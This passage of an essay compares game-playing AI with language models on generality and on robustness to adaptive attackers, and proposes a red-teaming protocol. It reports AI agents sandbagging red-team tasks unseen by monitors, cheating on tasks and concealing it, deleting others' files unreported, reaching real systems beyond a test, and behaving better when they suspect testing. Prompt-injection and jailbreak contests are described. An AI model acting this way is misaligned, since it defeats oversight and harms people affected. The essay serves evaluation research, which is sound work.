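Nobody has measured how many losses people need before they can handle something as strange as the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues expected that someone who could stop one version of the attack could stop them all, but they didn't test this. People are also slow to overcome some weaknesses. Many optical illusions still fool people who know exactly how they work.

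It may also be fairer to compare a person with KataGo plus its training process, because KataGo's developers release it in a form that doesn't learn during a match. With further training, KataGo did recover from the original ring attack, though not from later versions of it. By Chollet's reasoning, however, part of the credit for that recovery belongs to David Wu, who chose the practice positions by hand.

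Developers could also make a program appear to recover without learning anything, by giving it ten different strategies and having it switch after each loss. DeepMind did something similar in AlphaStar's early matches, using a different agent for each game. To rule this out, a tester could wait until the program beats an attack, then change the attack while keeping the idea behind it. For example, a program that had learned why a small ring was in danger should also be able to save a large one.

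A language model's behavior is less fixed than KataGo's. Developers usually stop adjusting the network before release, but the model can still use what happened earlier in a task. If it writes down that a plan failed and reads the note later, it can choose a different plan without any change to the network. AlphaStar also had a memory, but was trained to use it only in StarCraft II. A model that can use its notes in any kind of task could in principle recover from many kinds of exploit.

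### From fixed puzzles to unfamiliar games

Researchers have long built programs to play games that the researchers did not know in advance. In 1992 Barney Pell's Metagamer could play new chess-like games from a formal description of their rules, and Stanford University later organised competitions in general game playing. *Learning to Play* points out that AlphaZero is less general than such programs in one respect. People must design its inputs and outputs for each game, while a general game player generates them from the rules.

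In his 2019 paper, Chollet introduced a test of this ability without games, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern. Every task has a different rule, and some tasks stay private so that developers can't prepare for them. People can solve most of the tasks without practice, and Chollet thought no machine learning method of the time could.

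The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. By 2024 the best score was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, takes people about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives its best competition score in 2025 as 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 91.25% in December 2026, with four teams passing the 85% needed for the grand prize.

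Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles, which Chollet had wanted to prevent. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent and solve new tasks of the same type, checks the answers and trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks, which may cover most of the ideas in the private set. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, also found a sign that models had trained on the benchmark's data. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a grid of plain numbers without mentioning the benchmark or its colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers.

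Another result suggests that narrow training can supply much of the skill ARC-AGI-2 requires. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. General language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters. The model's score is well above the winning score of 2025, although the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

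### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions are no advantage. The player must experiment to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

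The designers avoided words, numbers, everyday objects and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as the idea that objects persist and can block each other. To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered whether one program could solve two of them with at most half the code of two separate solutions. If each game's solution takes 1,000 lines and one 1,000-line program could solve both, the games are probably too similar. They also checked that a player pressing keys at random for a million steps could not get past any level after the first.

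Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The ARC Prize foundation uses 55 for its own evaluations and keeps the other 55 for its competition (*Schema*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need the first time they play a game. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it. Later levels count for more. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

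This is close to the test that Chollet proposed in 2019, because it counts experience and developers don't know the tasks used for the main scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match human learning efficiency, and ARC-AGI-3 measures one form of that efficiency directly.

### Results in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra described the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and used it to plan.

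The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. The table shows the best result for each model.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
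|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

Much of the credit for a gap of 30 to 50 points could belong to the people who wrote the software, depending on what the software adds. A provider adapter has no information about the games, and a company can use the same one for any long task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. People rely on the same kind of memory when they play, so the adapter scores seem the fairer comparison with people. The standard scores still show how much models lose without that memory.

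Other harnesses contain more of their developers' ideas. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This method scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If a game went badly, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better score, which a first-time human player can't do. They also used the 25 public games, which anyone can study, so these results are weaker evidence of generality than Astra's, which came from games outside the public set. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own harness, and credits the whole system for the result.

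The annual competition is stricter, requiring entries to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won it in December 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. The entry tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The entry therefore learned during play, which KataGo and OpenAI Five did not do, although its developer had designed the routine for this benchmark.

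These results have some limits as evidence of general learning. The score counts actions but not computation, so a model can use any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game if it covered all 55. Developers may also have trained later models on similar games, as they probably did with the earlier puzzles. Scores rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, but the scores alone don't show how much of that rise came from better general learning and how much from practice on similar games.

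Changing a task partway through would help to distinguish a system that adapts from one that repeats what worked before. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that scores based on human efficiency do not show whether a system changes its reasoning when the task or the evidence changes. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a tester could let a model master three levels, then reverse what one key does. A model that noticed after one or two surprising moves would be adapting, while one that kept following its old notes would be acting like AlphaStar when it kept marching its army home. With written problems, a tester can reword a known problem without changing its answer, or change one detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on memory will tend to fail the changed problem even if it solves the reworded one.

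### Theorems and freelance work

An open mathematical problem meets Chollet's condition in a very strong form, because developers can't build in a solution that nobody knows or include it in the training data. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

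These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that a trained network can only repeat small variations on its examples. They also came from general models that can hold a conversation and write software, whereas KataGo can only play Go. But people had stated the problems, and for the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the approach part of the way. Mathematics also has a huge literature to learn from, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current models reason well mainly where they have both advantages.

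GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uneven such abilities can be. It had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it scored under 8% on simple games that untrained people can finish. The score was low partly because the harness kept it from seeing its earlier reasoning. Even so, someone who knew only about the proof would have badly overestimated its score on the games.

Paid work offers a broader test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A model limited to a single skill could not reach that score, because the projects require different skills and were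 not designed with AI in mind.

Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on nearly 59% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. According to the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra met the standard on about 21%, although it had beaten the median human tester on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people who are new to a game, while the Remote Labor Index compares them with professionals who may have years of experience. A typical untrained person would probably also fail most of the freelance projects, so a low score on them does not by itself show that a model learns slowly.

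Chollet expected that a system able to solve his puzzles as well as people would be useful for almost the whole range of human tasks. He called this "highly speculative" and asked for studies of how well puzzle scores predicted success elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a system can play unfamiliar puzzle games almost perfectly and still often fail at ordinary professional work.

### What remains of the 2019 criticism

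In 2019 Chollet described neural networks as systems that could handle only new cases of familiar tasks, although he allowed that later methods might do better. He judged that even the most advanced AI lacked flexibility. After the results of 2026, that judgment no longer holds. General models have learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and completed a large share of varied freelance projects. If flexibility means coping with a broad family of tasks that developers did not foresee, the best models now have a good deal of it. It is less clear whether they have generality in his sense, which would cover the whole range of human experience, because they still fail at much of what people do for a living.

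He is still right that a developer can produce great skill at one game without producing any at another. The success of language models does not make Deep Blue, OpenAI Five or KataGo any more general. The history of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 supports his warning that developers can produce skill with training data, even on a test he designed to prevent this.

The results also do not show how efficient the models are by his formula, which counts everything a system knows before it starts a task. Language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 removed most cultural knowledge from the games, but they could not remove what a model has learned about puzzles, programming and planning. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer actions than most people, but it started with much more experience.

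These scores also don't measure how easy the models are to exploit. A program can be superhuman at Go and still lose to an amateur's trick, and a model that learns new games quickly could have equally serious weaknesses. None of the tests of unseen games, open theorems or freelance work includes an opponent who studies the model's failures and tries again.

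## Testing language models against people and programs that adapt

Developers of language models have people look for weaknesses before release, and they also run programs that adjust their attacks to the model's replies. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies each major model. The system cards from late 2026 cover more kinds of testing than any of the game developers attempted, but some of the tests involved much less effort than it took to find the weakness in KataGo.

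### What developers test before release

A static test gives a model a fixed set of cases and counts its failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats such tests as a way to measure known risks. The company supplements them by monitoring models during training and use, including simulated use, and by running adversarial audits, in which auditors try to make a model misbehave. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used difficult requests from real users and from human red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

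OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which of its alignment tests the developers built after training, which is useful because the model can't have been trained on those tests. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, includes work by two outside organisations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on the model's capabilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behavior and reviewed what it had done during pilot use. In a trial with 16 participants in each of two research scenarios, most participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model.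 The trial measured how much the model helps people, not how easily they can make it fail.

Automated attackers come closest to the programs that beat KataGo. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent against adaptive prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads while it works. The attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be

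1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 56%.

Successes probably cluster in a few scenarios, so the true figure would be lower for a typical scenario and higher for the weakest ones. Even when the rate looks close to zero, there can be weaknesses that a patient attacker would find. Two hundred attempts is few compared with the roughly one million games played by the adversary that learned to capture KataGo's rings.

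Developers increasingly use language models as attackers, which adds another uncertainty. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. When an automated attacker found nothing, game researchers only had to consider whether the target was hard to break or the attacker was weak, but developers using a language model also have to consider whether it used its full ability.

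Language model developers use a wider range of testers than the developers of game-playing AIs did. OpenAI rated OpenAI Five mostly by playing it against agents from its own training runs, which shared its habits. Real users and government testers don't share a language model's habits in this way. But Deep Blue only played chess, and its developers had Joel Benjamin look for weaknesses in it for about nine months. A language model has far more abilities to test, so a few hours of an expert's time cover much less of what it can do.

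### Fixed tests and public contests

The security company Gray Swan, which tests models for several leading developers, uses both fixed tests and open contests. It publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One fixed test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

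The test has 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is informative, but each score is an average over the scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. Anyone who knew which scenario made the first model cheat could use it to make that model cheat every time.

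Fixed tests are good at detecting common failures. AISI did not need clever attackers to find that all five frontier models it tested in 2026 cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A fixed test can detect a rare failure only if somebody has thought of the right case.

Gray Swan's contests test models against people who can change their approach after each refusal. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first one, held in September 2024. Contestants broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours because their developers had put far more money and attention into safeguards, but skilled contestants could usually get past those safeguards within about a day.

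Models have since become much harder to break. In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan ranked 24 models by how often attempts to break them succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt against a model had the same chance of success, it would take about 333 attempts on average to break GPT-6.1 Terra and about nine to break Nemotron. But 1,000 attempts would still give a 95% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra at least once.

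Real testers vary in their chance of success. Alongside the November results, Gray Swan reports that 4,508 testers sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8%. If each message had a 2.8% chance, almost anyone who sent 200 messages would have succeeded at least once. The average tester sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 testers ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Many of the others probably gave up early, and the successful ones must also have had much better methods or easier targets. The Arena's results were similarly uneven, with one team winning ten games in a row while thousands won none.

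Gray Swan's contestants don't know which model they are attacking. AlphaStar also played anonymously, but unlike its opponents, Gray Swan's contestants know they are looking for weaknesses and can keep trying. Hiding the models' names makes the comparison between them fairer, because contestants can't single out a model with a bad reputation.

Gray Swan also reuses attacks from its contests in its fixed tests. This makes the tests more realistic, but they still cover only known weaknesses. If few of these attacks succeed, that wouldn't show whether the model can handle the whole type of attack or only the versions in the collection.

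A falling break rate is also hard to interpret if the testers change. Kahn quotes Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that attacks on agents now require much more technical skill, and that fewer people can and will do them. The best contestant in the early days was a lawyer from Melbourne. Developers have improved their safeguards, but part of any drop in the break rate could be due to fewer good attackers.

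### Repairs that fit the test

When a model fails a test, its developer usually trains it to do better. The easiest way is to train on cases that resemble the test, which can raise the score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. In Anthropic's study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried this and several alternatives on older Claude models. One of their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

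Other training generalized better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. The training examples most like the test therefore helped least outside it. Similarly, training KataGo on ring positions stopped the known attacks but left the program vulnerable to new versions of them.

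Unlike a Go network such as KataGo, a language model can learn from a written explanation, which may be why the broader training worked better. However, none of these results came from testing against an opponent who was trying to defeat the repair. The separate audits showed that the improvement extended to new situations, which is roughly what Chollet calls robustness, but they did not show how hard the improved models were to exploit.

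Outsiders often can't tell which kind of repair a company has made. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on various alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Building some tests after training, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a new test may closely resemble the ones developers had in mind during training.

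### What testing has caught and missed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, a month before its planned release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The game developers had no comparable reason to hold a program back, because losing a game did no harm. OpenAI's decision shows that internal tests can find problems serious enough to stop a release, but not how many similar problems they miss.

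Testers can also miss a problem by running a test too few times. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have had about a 50% chance of missing the problem in three runs, and about a 10% chance in ten.

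A complete record of a model's actions helps only if someone searches the right part of it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests with internet access. The company came across those tests in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the scan found no further cases as serious. In all four incidents, a setup error had connected the model to the internet, although it had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation.

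METR has questioned whether Anthropic's methods would detect a worse problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, is low. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that affects everything they do. Misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, as KataGo's weakness with rings did, is harder to exclude. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that some forms of it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

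In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

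METR did not find a hidden problem, but it had little chance of finding one because it worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could block publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument, but only indirect evidence about the models.

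Ordinary users also find failures after release. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and classed 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, and they don't give a failure rate because the number of tasks the agents completed is unknown. They are more useful as a source of new test cases, like the replays that AlphaStar's opponents shared.

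### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Unlike a Go program, which wins or loses under rules that both sides can check, a language model has no agreed win condition, so two testers can disagree about whether it has failed. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives a good example. GPT-6 Astra was told that the test was of its ability to play chess, and a chess engine was available on the computer. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

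Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, even though using the engine looks like cheating. When he added a definition that limited "own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few to show that it never would, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in five games about once in 20 tries. But the drop from 20 games out of 20 is far too large to be chance. A tester could get a cheating rate near 100% or near zero from the same model by changing a few sentences. The dispute about KataGo's passing was a smaller version of this problem, though the two sides there had a written scoring rule to argue over.

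The range of possible inputs is also far larger for a language model than for a Go program. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from each turn. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. A message of 20 tokens can take about 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are gibberish, but an agent may read thousands of pages during a task, and an attacker may have written any of them. No list of test cases can cover more than a tiny part of these inputs, so testers have to choose which parts to search.

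KataGo played the same way whether or not anything depended on the game, but a language model can work out from its instructions that it is probably being tested, and may behave better as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic both list this among the limits of their tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. Good results in an obvious test are therefore weaker evidence, but bad results are less affected, unless the model broke the rules only because it thought the situation was simulated.

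Some differences favour the developer. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, block someone who keeps attacking it, and update it within days. OpenAI Five remained vulnerable to the same strategy throughout the Arena, whereas a language model provider could start fixing a model after the first few failures. The company can also put safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable has extra safeguards for general use, and Mythos has fewer. A test result for one version may not hold for the other, and every update makes earlier results a little less reliable.

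These advantages disappear when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy can then attack it in private for as long as they like, as people can with KataGo, and the developer can't monitor the attempts or replace the copies. An attacker can also inspect the weights, whereas KataGo's adversary could only read the network's outputs. A weakness in an open model may also exist in closed ones, just as different Go programs shared the weakness with rings.

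### A test protocol

The record of the game programs suggests a way for developers to test for exploits before release. The test starts with a fixed version of the model, including the safeguards users will get, and a written definition of failure. Hoang's result is a reason to have several people read the instructions first and to run the test with more than one wording. This step requires little except time, though it delays any improvements the developers want to make meanwhile. It cannot reveal a type of harm that nobody thought to describe.

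The same testers should then attack the same version repeatedly, over days or weeks, so that they can build on whatever works, as MaNa did against AlphaStar. Suppose a developer hires 30 testers for 40 hours each at $100 an hour. That costs $120,000, which is less than half of the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn contest. If none of the testers succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who could succeed in the same time is

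1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Gray Swan's contest community has about 15,000 members. If they were all as good as the hired testers, the result would still be consistent with up to 1,400 of them being able to break the model in a week's work. Lowering that limit to 1% of members would take about 300 testers and $1.2 million. Even then, the test would not cover people with more time or better tools, so some of the budget should go to automated attackers that can train against the model for much longer than a person could work by hand.

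For each tester, the developer should report the number of attempts and hours before the first failure, and how often the tester could repeat it. A single break rate hides this. Take two models that each face 100 testers, with 100 attempts per tester:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks per attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Testers with at least one break | 100 | 1 |
| Success rate of the best tester | 1% | 100% |

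Model A fails occasionally for everyone, whereas Model B has one weakness that a single tester found and could use every time. If that method became public, anyone able to follow it could do the same. The report must also include the hours of testers who never succeeded, because averaging only the successful testers' hours would make the model look easier to break than it was. Keeping these records takes little work, but they can't show whether a success depended on rare skill, so the developer should give the method to a few other testers and measure how long they need to copy it. Sharing the method risks leaks, which is one reason to use vetted people under confidentiality agreements, as Gray Swan does in its private contests.

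Every repair needs a new round of testing. Rerunning the old attack is only a first check, since KataGo's repairs all passed it. The original testers should try to adapt their method, because they know the weakness best and can quickly find out whether the repair covers variations. New testers who haven't heard about the old weakness are more likely to look elsewhere. The developer should also repeat some unrelated tests, partly to make sure the repair hasn't made the model worse at ordinary work.

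Retesting after each repair is the most expensive part. Using 30 new testers and the 30 original ones would cost another $240,000 each time at the same rates, and a model might need several repairs. A developer could save money by using fewer testers after small changes, but would learn less about whether each repair worked. No number of rounds can show that a model has no weaknesses left, and KataGo's network still had a weakness after nine rounds.

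The rounds can show whether successful attacks are becoming harder to find. If testers of similar skill need two hours to find the first successful attack in the first round, 30 in the second and more than 1,000 in the third, the repairs are probably working. If it takes about two hours every time, the developer is fixing individual attacks but not the underlying weakness. A company that hosts its own model might reasonably release it after the second round and keep monitoring. One that plans to publish the weights has more reason to pay for the third, since it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.
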